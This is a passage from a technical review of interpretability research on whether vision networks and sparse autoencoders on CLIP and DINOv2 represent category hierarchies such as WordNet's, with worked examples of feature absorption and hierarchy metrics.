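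| Mode | $s$ | Half learned at | Within 0.001 of $s$ at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 1.5τ | 3.0τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ | 4.3τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5τ | 6.9τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ | 6.9τ |

Between the second and third transitions, the network separates animals from plants but hardly separates one animal from another. Because one of the two animals flies, the network's prediction that a salmon flies climbs to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this kind of error to children's temporary false beliefs, for example that worms have bones.

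Learning some distinctions before others requires the second layer of weights. A single-layer network could represent the same table, but at any given time, all of its modes would be the same fraction of the way to their final values.

The hierarchy comes from the table of items and their properties. Saxe and colleagues generated larger sets of properties by passing them down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, and showed that broader splits then always have larger singular values, so the network learns them first. With other data, the network can learn a middle level first if its categories, such as birds and fish, differ enough to have negative similarity. Properties such as male and female, which cut across the tree, get their own modes. The network can learn a group only if it is coherent enough, but the threshold is low. Among 1,000 items with 1,600 properties, the network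 can pick out a group of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties, even when much of the table is noise.

A linear model can't compute "fur" from pixels, and it can't use a cue in one context and ignore it in another. For image classifiers, the most important limitation is that the theory assumes roughly uncorrelated inputs, so all the grouping has to come from properties shared in the outputs. In ImageNet, each class has its own label, so the outputs have no shared properties. If we replace the table above with one that has a separate label for each item, all four singular values equal 1, every mode rises at the same time, and no groups form.

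If an ImageNet classifier groups dogs together, the similarity must come from the photographs, which the theory leaves out by assumption. We should therefore expect the resulting tree to group classes by how they look.

### Which categories get confused

A network's mistakes are one way to see how it groups categories. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh and colleagues counted how often several convolutional classifiers mistook each ImageNet category for every other. When they reordered the categories by similarity, more than 98% of the mistakes fell within two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. If the blocks were equal in size, about half of random mistakes would fall within them. Each block contained smaller blocks, and the category order that revealed them resembled WordNet's.

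They also tracked how this pattern developed as AlexNet trained. Both large blocks were visible after one pass through the training data. Subgroups emerged during the second pass, and by the end of training, most remaining confusions were within narrow groups. This order matches what the linear theory predicts for tree-like data, although AlexNet is far from linear.

The broad distinctions were also available in the network's first layers. A simple classifier trained on the early layers' activations separated the high-level groups almost as well as the full network did, while separating narrow groups required deeper layers. In GoogLeNet, some units in a later layer picked out wheeled vehicles, but no unit in an early layer did. This evidence favours a general-to-specific order across layers, one of the two possibilities for the kind-of relation. But early layers detect colours, edges and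 textures. If those are enough to tell natural objects from artefacts, the network can make the broadest split in the tree without anything like a concept of "natural object".

Other results from the same study also suggest that appearance is important. The units that responded to whole groups mostly relied on shape, pose or background. Background helped to separate fish and geological formations from other classes. Some units that detected the pose of vehicles also responded strongly to mammals. WordNet has a "devices" group, but no unit distinguished its members from other classes, presumably because devices have no common look. The network often confused two sets of fruit that WordNet puts in different branches.

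The researchers came closest to an intervention when they converted the test photographs to grey. Precision fell by 60% for the fruit group and by 67% for prepared dishes, and the network mixed up food with tableware, fungi and fish. Precision for electronic equipment, which comes in many colours, did not fall. So the network relies on colour to group foods, and taxonomy has no influence once the colour is gone.

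The network also confuses parts with wholes, such as "wing" with "airplane" and "monitor" with "desktop computer", so its confusions mix relations that the claims about hierarchy need to keep separate.

Alsallakh and colleagues built the class hierarchy into AlexNet's training by adding side branches that had to name broad groups from the early layers and narrower ones from later layers. They removed the branches after training. The error rate for the network's first answer fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. They credit the hierarchy for the whole gain, but acknowledge that the branches also give early layers a more direct training signal. Separating the two effects would require training a version with randomly chosen groups.

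Two other experiments trained networks on the broader categories. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on groups such as bird, boat and cat made very few errors between groups. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) compared networks trained on broad everyday labels with networks trained only on narrow ones. The networks with only narrow labels still formed clusters for the everyday categories, but these were looser and had less distinct boundaries.

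### Following features through training

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked the features inside a network, rather than the confusions in its outputs, in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 passes and fitted separate SAEs to the class token in every layer at many stages of training. They then matched features that responded to the same pictures.

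They sorted the features by the categories that activated them. A feature counted as class-specific if its second-best category produced less than half the activation of its best one. It counted as a superclass feature if two to ten categories produced similar activations, the next one dropped below half, and the group shared an immediate parent in WordNet. For selected layers, the counts were:

| Type of feature | After 1 pass | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
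|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific | 70 | 259 | 401 | 461 |
| Superclass | 0 | 22 | 35 | 42 |
| Other | 755 | 678 | 872 | 903 |
| All active features | 825 | 959 | 1,308 | 1,406 |

Seventy features for single categories exist before any superclass feature appears. This need not contradict the theory, because the definition of a superclass feature excludes the broad groups that the theory expects first. A feature for all animals, or even for all dogs, covers far more than ten categories and would be counted as "other", which holds nine tenths of the features after the first pass. The table does show that features for small families of categories stay rare. They make up 3% of the total at the end, compared with 33% for single categories.

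The layers also settled in a different order from the older result. In AlexNet, the early layers converged within two passes and the deep ones later, whereas in the transformer the deeper layers stabilised sooner and more firmly than the shallow ones. Features that changed layers mostly moved to earlier ones, and most of this movement happened early in training. Where movement was strongest, it averaged up to about two and a half layers. The two studies measured stability differently, so the architecture may not be the only reason they disagree. Järve and colleagues also used one small model, trained their SAEs for a fixed time rather than until they converged, and found no link between a feature's type and its movement. It remains unclear from this evidence whether transformers learn broad categories before narrow ones.

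### DINOv2's features against the WordNet tree

DINOv2 is trained without category names, so it is a cleaner test of what a network can learn from pictures alone than a label-trained network, which is given the names of the narrow categories. Olson and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to train an SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, then tested whether the categories that activate a feature form a branch of WordNet.

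They used two measures. For a feature that fires on a set of categories $C$, they first find the lowest common hypernym $h$, the narrowest WordNet group that contains the whole set. The feature's height is the average number of steps from its categories up to $h$. A high value means that the feature, if it represents anything in the tree, represents something abstract. The second measure, ontological coverage, is the share of the group's ImageNet categories that activate the feature:

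$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of ImageNet categories below $h$. One feature in layer 24 fires on seven species of bird. ImageNet has 59 bird categories, so its coverage is 7/59, or 0.119. A feature in layer 36 fires on grey whales and killer whales, the only two whales in ImageNet, so its coverage is 2/2, or 1. Grey whale is two steps below "whale" in WordNet and killer whale is three, which gives a height of 2.5.

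A single outlier can greatly reduce the coverage of a large group. If a feature fired on all 59 birds and one lizard, the lowest common hypernym would change from "bird" to "vertebrate", which has hundreds of ImageNet categories, so coverage would drop sharply. Coverage is also trivially 1 for any feature that fires on a single category, so only features that fire on several categories count as evidence.

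In layer 24, most features fired either on one category or on many unrelated ones. Coverage improved in later layers, and layer 36 had 90 multi-class features with a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but this conflicts with its results. In the early layers, the class token contained so little information that simple classifiers couldn't use it to name categories.

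Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that layer 36 had 9,484 active features, so the 90 that matched a WordNet group exactly were fewer than one in a hundred. Exact matches are much rarer without a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the counts over all 40 layers.

| | Directions tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
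|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The matches are therefore not due to chance, but they may reflect similar appearance rather than taxonomy. Grey whales and killer whales are large, smooth, dark animals photographed in the sea, so any method that grouped pictures by appearance could put them together. A fairer baseline would build groups from appearance alone and count how many happen to be branches of WordNet. The examples Olson and colleagues name are also small groups with a distinctive look, and none is as large as "bird" or as visually mixed as "device".

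The study includes no ablation, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the whale feature for both whale categories. It also doesn't test whether a whale feature is the parent of a killer whale feature in any sense beyond firing on more categories. Some researchers have tried to build parent-child relations into the SAE by organizing its dictionary as a tree.

### A child as its parent plus a difference

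A family tree could also exist in the directions of the features. On an account first developed for language models, the vector for "cat" is the vector for "mammal" plus a difference that distinguishes cats from other mammals. The difference should be perpendicular to the parent:

$$(v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}}) \cdot v_{\text{parent}} = 0$$

Suppose "animal" is (3, 0, 0), "mammal" is (3, 2, 0) and "cat" is (3, 2, 1). Going from "mammal" to "cat" adds (0, 0, 1), which changes nothing along the direction for "mammal", so the cat is more specific but no less a mammal. The vector for "cat" is the sum of the steps from the root, (3, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (3, 2, 1). In the ideal version, the differences between sibling categories and their parent spread out as evenly as possible, so two siblings differ from their parent in opposite directions and three differ in directions 120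 degrees apart. A tree with 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent, like WordNet's ImageNet branches, needs at least 14 + 25 − 1 = 38 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 in CLIP's vectors.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) uses this geometry to explain why a photo gets its label. Its dictionary contains one difference vector for each WordNet group, and the method looks for a few entries that add up to the photo's CLIP vector. An ordinary search repeatedly picks the entry that best matches the part of the vector still unexplained, so it may describe a cat as "animal" plus a bit of "vehicle". This method instead starts at the root of the hierarchy and considers only the children of the last group it chose. It keeps several partial paths at once so that one wrong choice near the top doesn't ruin the result.

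On ImageNet and two smaller datasets, this method recovered the correct path more accurately than the other interpretable methods. Part of the advantage comes from its search returning only valid paths, which the test rewards. But it also did better than a baseline that walked down the same tree by choosing the nearest group at each step. It also classified more accurately than the interpretable alternatives when there were few training photographs per category. So the tree is a useful guide to CLIP's vectors, at least for recognising categories from a few examples.

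All of this supplies WordNet from outside, and the evidence that CLIP itself has the parent-plus-difference geometry is much weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues measured the angles and found the differences close to perpendicular to their parents, while randomly paired differences and parents were not. However, they had computed each parent as the average of its children. Take two categories with vectors $a$ and $b$. The parent is $(a + b)/2$, the first child's difference is $(a - b)/2$, and

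$$\frac{a - b}{2} \cdot \frac{a + b}{2} = \frac{|a|^2 - |b|^2}{4}.$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the result is zero, whether the categories are related, like corgi and beagle, or unrelated, like corgi and teapot. With more children, the individual products can differ from zero, but their average is still exactly zero. Random pairing doesn't control for this, because it breaks the link between a parent and the children it was averaged from. A better control would shuffle the categories among the parents and recompute the averages.

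Their other test is more informative because a shuffled tree would presumably fail it. Most WordNet branches formed tight cones in CLIP's space, with few outsiders inside them. But CLIP learns from captions, which can use the word "animal" for a lizard whatever it looks like, so the tight branches may come as much from language as from vision.

### Lizards among the fruit

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested the important cases, where visual similarity and category membership disagree, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They showed people three pictures and asked which was the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out is the picture left over when the two most similar vectors are paired. Random guessing agrees with people a third of the time. Coarse questions used pictures from broadly different categories, fine questions used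 pictures from within one category, and boundary questions tested where a category ends.

| Type of question | Lowest network | Highest network | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% (ViT-B, trained on labels) | 57.4% (DINOv2) | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% (ViT-B, trained on labels) | 62.9% (DINOv1) | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4% (CapPa, trained on captions) | 93.7% (ViT-L) | 89.2% |

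On the coarse questions, the label-trained ViT-B did little better than guessing. Its vectors for lizards lay near those for some plants and fruits, which have similar textures, colours or backgrounds. We would expect this from a hierarchy based on appearance, and it is hard to reconcile with a network that has learned "animal" as the parent category of "lizard".

This is compatible with 98% of a classifier's mistakes staying on the right side of the line between natural objects and artefacts. Lizards and fruit are both natural, so confusing them would not cross that line. The two methods also measure different distances. Confusions involve the categories closest to the correct one, which for a beagle are other hounds. The coarse questions compare categories that are all far apart, and training the network on separate labels does little to order those distances. A network can therefore separate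 animals from fruit when naming them while still placing some animals nearer to fruit than to other animals.

DINOv2 came closest to people on the coarse questions even though it was trained without labels or captions, so images alone must provide a fair amount of the broad grouping that people use. Its whale and warship features are consistent with this.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted a large model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to retrain the others. Agreement on the coarse questions rose to between 65.7% and 68.6%, higher than the agreement between individual people. The representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals and further from those of plants. The retrained networks also did better on BREEDS, a set of tests in which each broad category contains different subcategories in training and testing. For example, a network might learn "dog"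 from some breeds and be tested on others. Ordinary training evidently leaves out some broad structure that networks can use when it is added.

Networks can also develop that structure without a taxonomy or similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) replaced ImageNet's labels with a handful of coarse categories, made by dividing pictures along the main directions in which an existing network's activations vary. Networks trained on these categories developed representations that resemble people's. Some of the existing networks had been trained on ImageNet labels or captions, so human categories may have shaped the divisions. But categories derived from DINOv3, a self-supervised network, gave similar trends, and so did coarse categories from the upper levels of WordNet.

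## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2: can a tree of concepts be recovered?

Olson and colleagues found a feature for whales in DINOv2. If it is the parent of a feature for killer whales, it should fire whenever the killer whale feature does, since every killer whale is a whale. In ordinary SAEs, the broader feature often fails to fire in such cases because training rewards switching it off.

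### Why the parent feature switches off

Once a dictionary has a feature for whole corgis, the sparsity penalty is lower for that feature alone than for "dog" plus a detail, so absorption follows. An example with two features shows why training would create a whole-corgi feature. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is active when a picture shows a dog, and the second when it shows whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A generic dog produces (1, 0) and a corgi produces (1, 1). The SAE's first feature is "dog", with direction (1, 0). Its second feature could be either the difference alone, (0, 1), or the whole corgi, (0.71, 0.71), which includes the dog part.

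| Second feature | Generic dog | Corgi | Sum of strengths for the corgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference only | "dog" at 1 | "dog" at 1, second feature at 1 | 2 |
| Whole corgi | "dog" at 1 | second feature at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both pictures perfectly. But the loss also includes λ times the sum of the strengths, so training favours the dictionary with a feature for the whole corgi, however rare corgis are. The feature labelled "dog" then activates only for dogs that aren't corgis. A researcher who ablated it would see no change on corgi photos and might conclude that the network has no general dog feature.

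Many recent SAEs do not penalize activation strength. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the K largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. The incentive is much the same as with a penalty, because using one activation instead of two for a corgi leaves room among the K for one that represents the grass.

A larger dictionary can remove the parent feature. Suppose the only pictures are corgis at (2, 1) and beagles at (2, −1), so the breeds' shared component is larger than their difference from it. An SAE with one feature reconstructs them best with "dog", which leaves a squared error of 1 for each breed. A "corgi" feature would leave 0 for corgis but 3.2 for beagles. An SAE with two features can learn "corgi" and "beagle" and reconstruct both pictures perfectly without a "dog" feature. Keeping "dog" and still reconstructing both perfectly would take three features, because strengths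 can't be negative and each breed's difference needs its own direction. Two of the three would then have to fire for every picture. The replacement of one broad feature by several narrow ones as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting.

### Ways to keep the parent on

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) compared a standard TopK SAE with five types that impose some structure on the dictionary. Each SAE had about 6,144 features and used 64 of them per image.

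Two of the five are called Matryoshka SAEs, after the nested Russian dolls. The first kind nests dictionary sizes. It puts the features in a fixed order, and the first 96 have to reconstruct the picture on their own, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:l}$ is the reconstruction from the first $l$ features, the loss adds up the errors for all the sizes $l_j$:

$$L = \sum_j \|x - \hat{x}_{1:l_j}\|_2^2$$

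In the two-unit example, let the smallest group contain only "dog". For a corgi at (1, 1), this group leaves an error of 1 if "dog" fires and 2 if it does not. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the loss, and under the earlier penalty it would subtract only 0.59λ. The small groups have room only for broad features, and later groups can add detail.

The other Matryoshka SAE nests sparsity levels. It uses one dictionary to reconstruct each image several times, first with the 64 strongest features, then with 128, and eventually with all 6,144. The strictest level has the largest weight in the loss. At the looser levels, a parent feature that fires alongside its child doesn't displace another feature, which is probably why this version preserves more parents.

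A matching-pursuit SAE chooses features one at a time, each time taking the best match to the part of the picture's vector that is still unexplained. It could go from general to specific, choosing "dog" first and then a feature for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. But if the dictionary has a single feature for the whole corgi, that feature matches a corgi photo best and leaves nothing for "dog" to explain. Once the SAE has used a feature, others that point in a similar direction match the remainder poorly, so similar features seldom fire together.

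The fourth remedy, H-SAE, builds the tree into the dictionary. It has 361 parent features, each with its own 16 children. For every picture, it selects 32 parents and one child under each. A child can't contribute unless its parent is selected, which makes ordinary absorption impossible. The remaining type, EWG-SAE, sorts features into separate groups and penalises some groups more than others.

### From activations to a graph

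Only H-SAE comes with a list of parent and child features. For the other SAEs, Grandien and colleagues had to infer the links by checking which features fire together. They trained the SAEs on pictures from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and set aside 500,000 pictures to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. The SAEs took as input either whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 or patch vectors from Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that handles both text and images. They used fewer pictures for Gemma-4 because each one supplies 280 patches.

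The rule for drawing a link comes from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. To decide whether $i$ is a parent of $j$, it looks at all the pictures (or patches) on which $j$ fires and calculates how much of $j$'s activation falls where $i$ fires too:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{total activation of } j \text{ where } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fire}}{\text{total activation of } j}$$

Suppose "corgi" fires on three pictures with strengths 5, 4 and 1, and "dog" fires on the first two. Then $C$ is 9/10. Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, so "dog" just qualifies as a parent even though it didn't fire on one of the three pictures. They ignored features that fired on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 pictures, and deleted very small trees and features with hundreds of children. They also removed direct links between a feature and its grandparent.

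The graph doesn't show most of the damage from absorption, because the threshold excludes the affected pairs. A parent feature that is inactive for half of its child's activation, for example, gets no link to that child. The size of the graph therefore matters as much as the scores within it. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the number of features on the third level or lower in brackets.

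| Type of SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 (80) | 833 (102) | 854 (28) |
| EWG-SAE | 974 (3) | 465 (1) | 1,096 (6) |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 (2) | 428 (0) | 639 (14) |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 (1,147) | 1,976 (315) | 2,905 (588) |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 245 (0) |
| H-SAE (fixed in advance) | 6,137 (0) | 6,137 (0) | 6,137 (0) |

The standard SAE puts about a third of its CLIP features into trees, but almost all of these trees have only two levels. Grandien and colleagues describe nested sparsity as the only method that produces deeper trees. This is nearly true for CLIP but less accurate for DINOv2, where 12% of the features in the TopK graph are on the third level or lower, compared with 16% for nested sparsity.

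Matching pursuit produced no graph for CLIP or DINOv2, and only a single parent with its children in two of the three runs for Gemma-4. Yet it reconstructed CLIP's vectors best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained, while the other methods left 11% to 14%. A dictionary can therefore describe a network's activations well without containing a usable tree. Grandien and colleagues also tried linking features by similarity, which gave matching pursuit a graph of about 500 features for CLIP, but the parents were active in only 12% of the cases where their children were.

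### Seven measures of a good tree

The next step was to test whether the links are meaningful. Here are the seven measures, applied to a "dog" feature with "corgi" and "beagle" as its children.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar the pictures that activate one feature are to each other |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a parent has lower monosemanticity than its child |
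| Sibling similarity | How similar the "corgi" pictures are to the "beagle" pictures |
| Activation implication | How often "dog" fires when "corgi" fires |
| Activation dominance | How often "dog" is at least as strong as "corgi" when both fire |
| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child fires when "dog" fires |
| Conditional correlation | Whether "dog" is stronger on pictures where its strongest child is stronger |

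An invented set of five pictures shows why the last four are separate measures.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| "corgi" | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "beagle" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

"Dog" fires every time a child does, so activation implication is a perfect 1. The usual test for absorption checks only whether the parent fires, so by that test this dictionary has none. A child fires in four of the five "dog" pictures, which gives a refinement frequency of 0.8. Activation dominance is 2/3 for "corgi" and 0 for "beagle". But over the first four pictures, "dog" falls from 5 to 2 while the strongest child rises from 2 to 5, so the conditional correlation is −1, the worst possible value.

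Hierarchical abstractness has the weakest foundation, because it depends on the monosemanticity score. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the average score hardly changed when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. The score could still rank parents and children correctly even if its average is uninformative. When Grandien and colleagues applied the measure to ImageNet's category tree, using categories in place of features, the parent scored lower than the child in 94% of links. This is some evidence that the measure works for clean categories, but SAE features are often much messier.

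### Parents that weaken as their children strengthen

In the graph from the standard SAE, parents are broader than their children and siblings resemble each other. The activations are less orderly, since parents often have no active child, and when a parent and child are both active, their strengths are largely inconsistent. Grandien and colleagues describe a pattern they call soft absorption, in which a strongly active child weakens its parent's activation without reducing it to zero. The average conditional correlation was positive in every type of SAE, but each type also had many families with a negative correlation.

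The two-unit example suggests how this could happen. Suppose the child's direction is (0.6, 0.8), partly dog and partly corgi, and a picture produces (1, $t$), where $t$ is how corgi-like the dog is. The child must fire at $t/0.8$ to account for the second unit. This also supplies $0.75t$ of the first unit, leaving $1 - 0.75t$ for the parent, "dog". When $t$ is 0.4, the child fires at 0.5 and "dog" at 0.7. When $t$ is 0.8, the child fires at 1 and "dog" at only 0.4. When $t$ reaches 1.33, the parent doesn't fire, so ordinary absorption is the end point of the same process. The mixed direction also requires a lower total strength than a pure difference, 1.4 instead of 1.8 when $t$ is 0.8.

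None of the remedies removed this problem. EWG-SAE did no better than the standard SAE and was often slightly worse. Nested dictionary sizes reduced ordinary absorption, but most features were so broad that parents were no more general than their children. Nested sparsity did best overall, and its children were specific and often fired alongside general parents.

Some of the tree's depth may come from near-duplicate features, however. About 1,700 of the CLIP features had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, meaning that both fired on more than half of the pictures on which either did. This was rare at the top level and common below it. Grandien and colleagues call these features potentially redundant. A chain of three near-copies counts as three levels in the table, so some of those 1,147 deep features probably add little to the tree.

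H-SAE shows that a tree-shaped dictionary doesn't guarantee a tree of concepts. Its parents and children fired together by design, but the children were usually less coherent than the parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, a reasonable grouping, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the pictures that most activated one of them had nothing obvious in common. Soft absorption persisted in H-SAE too.

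### Chickens, eggs and two kinds of pool

The best trees group related concepts, but not every child is a kind of its parent. The nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP has a "birds" feature with various types of bird below it. One of these, "chicken", has roosters, hens and eggs as its children, though an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Angels also appear under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers.

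Grandien and colleagues count any more specific aspect of a concept as its child, so "tennis racket" can belong under "tennis". Wittenmayer and colleagues put both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" under "turtle", though the first is a kind of turtle and the second is a part of one. The rule for drawing links can't separate these cases because it links two features when one seldom fires without the other. That may be true of a kind, a part or something that merely tends to appear in the same pictures. These graphs are therefore weaker evidence for the kind-of relation than their tidy shape suggests.

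Context also causes outright errors. An automatic method named one parent feature "asheville", although it responded mainly to birds flying against the sky, and its children included features for the moon and for plants. Another parent, "moroccan", had children that responded to placeholder images. Wittenmayer and colleagues try to avoid accidental links by using small regions of a picture, since a cow and a field appear together less often in a patch than in a whole photo. People rated most of their parent-child pairs as mostly or fully related. An AI judge agreed with the direction of the link in about 80% of the pairs that were consistent and related, so about a fifth of these pairs may have the parent and child reversed.

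Their naming method supports the idea that a child stores its difference from its parent. They name each feature with the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the feature's direction. This worked for broad features in the first group of a Matryoshka SAE but failed for specific ones in later groups, so they added the parent's direction to the child's before looking for a word. Adding it should help if the child's direction contains only what the parent left out, as (0, 1) did for the corgi.

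The "pool" tree is harder to explain by appearance. Its top feature covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and billiards splits into two further features. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's captions, in which "pool" can mean water or a table game. The grouping isn't a visual category or a branch of any sensible taxonomy. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so a shared word could not have produced this grouping in that model.

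This example complicates their conclusion that the SAE's training method matters more than the encoder. The conclusion rests on similar trends across CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. For all three, nested sparsity gave the largest inferred graph and matching pursuit gave little or nothing. These trends are good evidence that the training method largely determines whether parents and children fire together. But the encoder also affects how much of a tree there is to find. Switching from CLIP to DINOv2 shrank the standard SAE's graph by 61%, more than switching from the standard SAE to nested dictionary sizes did for CLIP. The encoder also affects which concepts end up in the same tree, which none of the seven measures captures.

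### No single correct dictionary

If the tree changes with the SAE, it is unclear which version belongs to the network. Leask and colleagues made this objection more generally in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. A canonical dictionary would be the one correct list of features, and it would stay the same whatever SAE size or training method a researcher chose.

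The comparison gives the objection some support, because the same CLIP vectors yielded a graph of 3,341 features, one of 974 features, or no graph at all. When Grandien and colleagues repeated the training, the graphs were of similar size but may not have contained the same features. The right dictionary size is also hard to determine. Wittenmayer and colleagues tried about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 features. As the dictionary grew, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.2% to 78.6% and then stayed there, while a measure of how consistently a feature picks out the same thing fell from 0.488 to 0.418. They chose the middle size as a compromise, which is reasonable for a tool but doesn't show that the network itself uses that set of concepts.

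The objection doesn't make every tree arbitrary. Neither countries nor counties are the correct scale for a map, but the counties still lie inside the countries. A nested dictionary could in principle hold several scales at once and keep the links between them. A link that reappears across dictionaries of different types and sizes would be evidence that it isn't arbitrary. Comparing the seven scores across dictionaries doesn't test this, because two dictionaries can score equally well with entirely different links.

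### Checking features against people's labels

Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with human labels, which provide a reference independent of the SAE. They used two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as wing colour and belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 vectors, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, and looked for the features whose on-off pattern best matched each label.

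Klotz and colleagues allowed a label to match up to three features together. The first is the closest match, and each later one has to cover examples that the earlier ones missed. The label counts as detected if any of the three fires. This helps when a parent concept has been split among features for its children, since "dog" could be recovered as "corgi or beagle or poodle". A larger dictionary offers more candidates and so matches more labels by chance. To compare SAEs of different sizes fairly, they subtracted the score that an untrained SAE reached by the same procedure. On CLIP vectors, combinations still beat single features for every type of SAE. In general, then, no single feature in these dictionaries captures everything people mean by an attribute. A simple classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors did much better still, so the SAEs recovered only part of the information in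 those vectors.

A feature that responds to leaves can match the label "spotted breast" if most birds with spotted breasts are photographed among leaves. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, the editor might change a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and the background. In the scenes, it removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. For the birds, the score is the change in how often the features for the added attribute fire, minus the same change for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features fire on 20% of pictures before the edit and 60% after, and the "plain" features fire on 70% before and 40% after, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. An untrained SAE scored close to zero.

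Larger dictionaries often did better at matching labels but worse on the edited pictures. With standard TopK SAEs on birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the score for edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. Splitting could explain this, because a feature that fires only for spotted breasts on thrushes can help match the label but may not respond when an editor puts spots on a gull. The Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionary sizes, kept improving on edited scenes up to 2,048 features, but it scored lower overall than the other types. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

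These tests used separate attributes and objects, so they reveal splitting but don't test parent-child links. They also don't settle which SAE is the most interpretable, because the answer depends on the measure. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of SAE on three encoders and three sets of images. In one of its measures, a language model describes a feature from captions of the image regions that activate it, then predicts from that description where the feature will activate. The monosemanticity score didn't correlate strongly with this measure, and neither correlated strongly with any of the other measures.

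Matching pursuit, which showed almost no tree in the comparison by Grandien and colleagues, gave the most predictable features in six of the nine combinations. A dictionary with clear individual features may therefore still be a poor place to look for a hierarchy. The three types were not equally sparse, so the method itself may not be the reason its features were more predictable. The language model's scores correlated moderately with people's in a small survey of 14 pictures (correlation 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

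### Dividing a labelled concept into sub-concepts

Concept Splitting starts from a parent that people have already named, which avoids the problem of finding one. The method comes from *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* and works on classifiers that first predict a set of labelled concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and then use only these to choose the answer. For each concept, the classifier computes one vector for "present", $c^+$, and one for "absent", $c^-$, and mixes them according to the probability $p$ that the concept is present:

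$$c = p\,c^+ + (1 - p)\,c^-$$

The researchers train one SAE on the mixed vectors for "contains vegetables" from all the training pictures in which the classifier detects vegetables, and another on the vectors from the pictures without vegetables. One feature from the first SAE might fire for onions and another for carrots, and each supplies a new label for the training pictures. The researchers then train a second classifier with the new labels below the original one. No feature has to represent vegetables in general, so there is no parent for the penalty to absorb.

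The concept vectors had only 16 numbers each, and the SAEs had 12,288 features. With that many features, some will match a human concept by luck. The researchers kept a feature only if it matched a concept withheld during training, such as "contains onions", with a score above 0.7 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The second classifier then had to predict these sub-concepts on new pictures.

| Pictures | Example of a parent and sub-concept | With the new labels | Same design without them |
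|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | "first digit above 3", "first digit is 6" | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Coloured shapes | "polygon", "square" | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Birds | "light wing", "white wing" | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Animals | "patterned", "stripes" | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Rendered kitchens | "contains fruit", "contains apples" | 0.88 | 0.75 |

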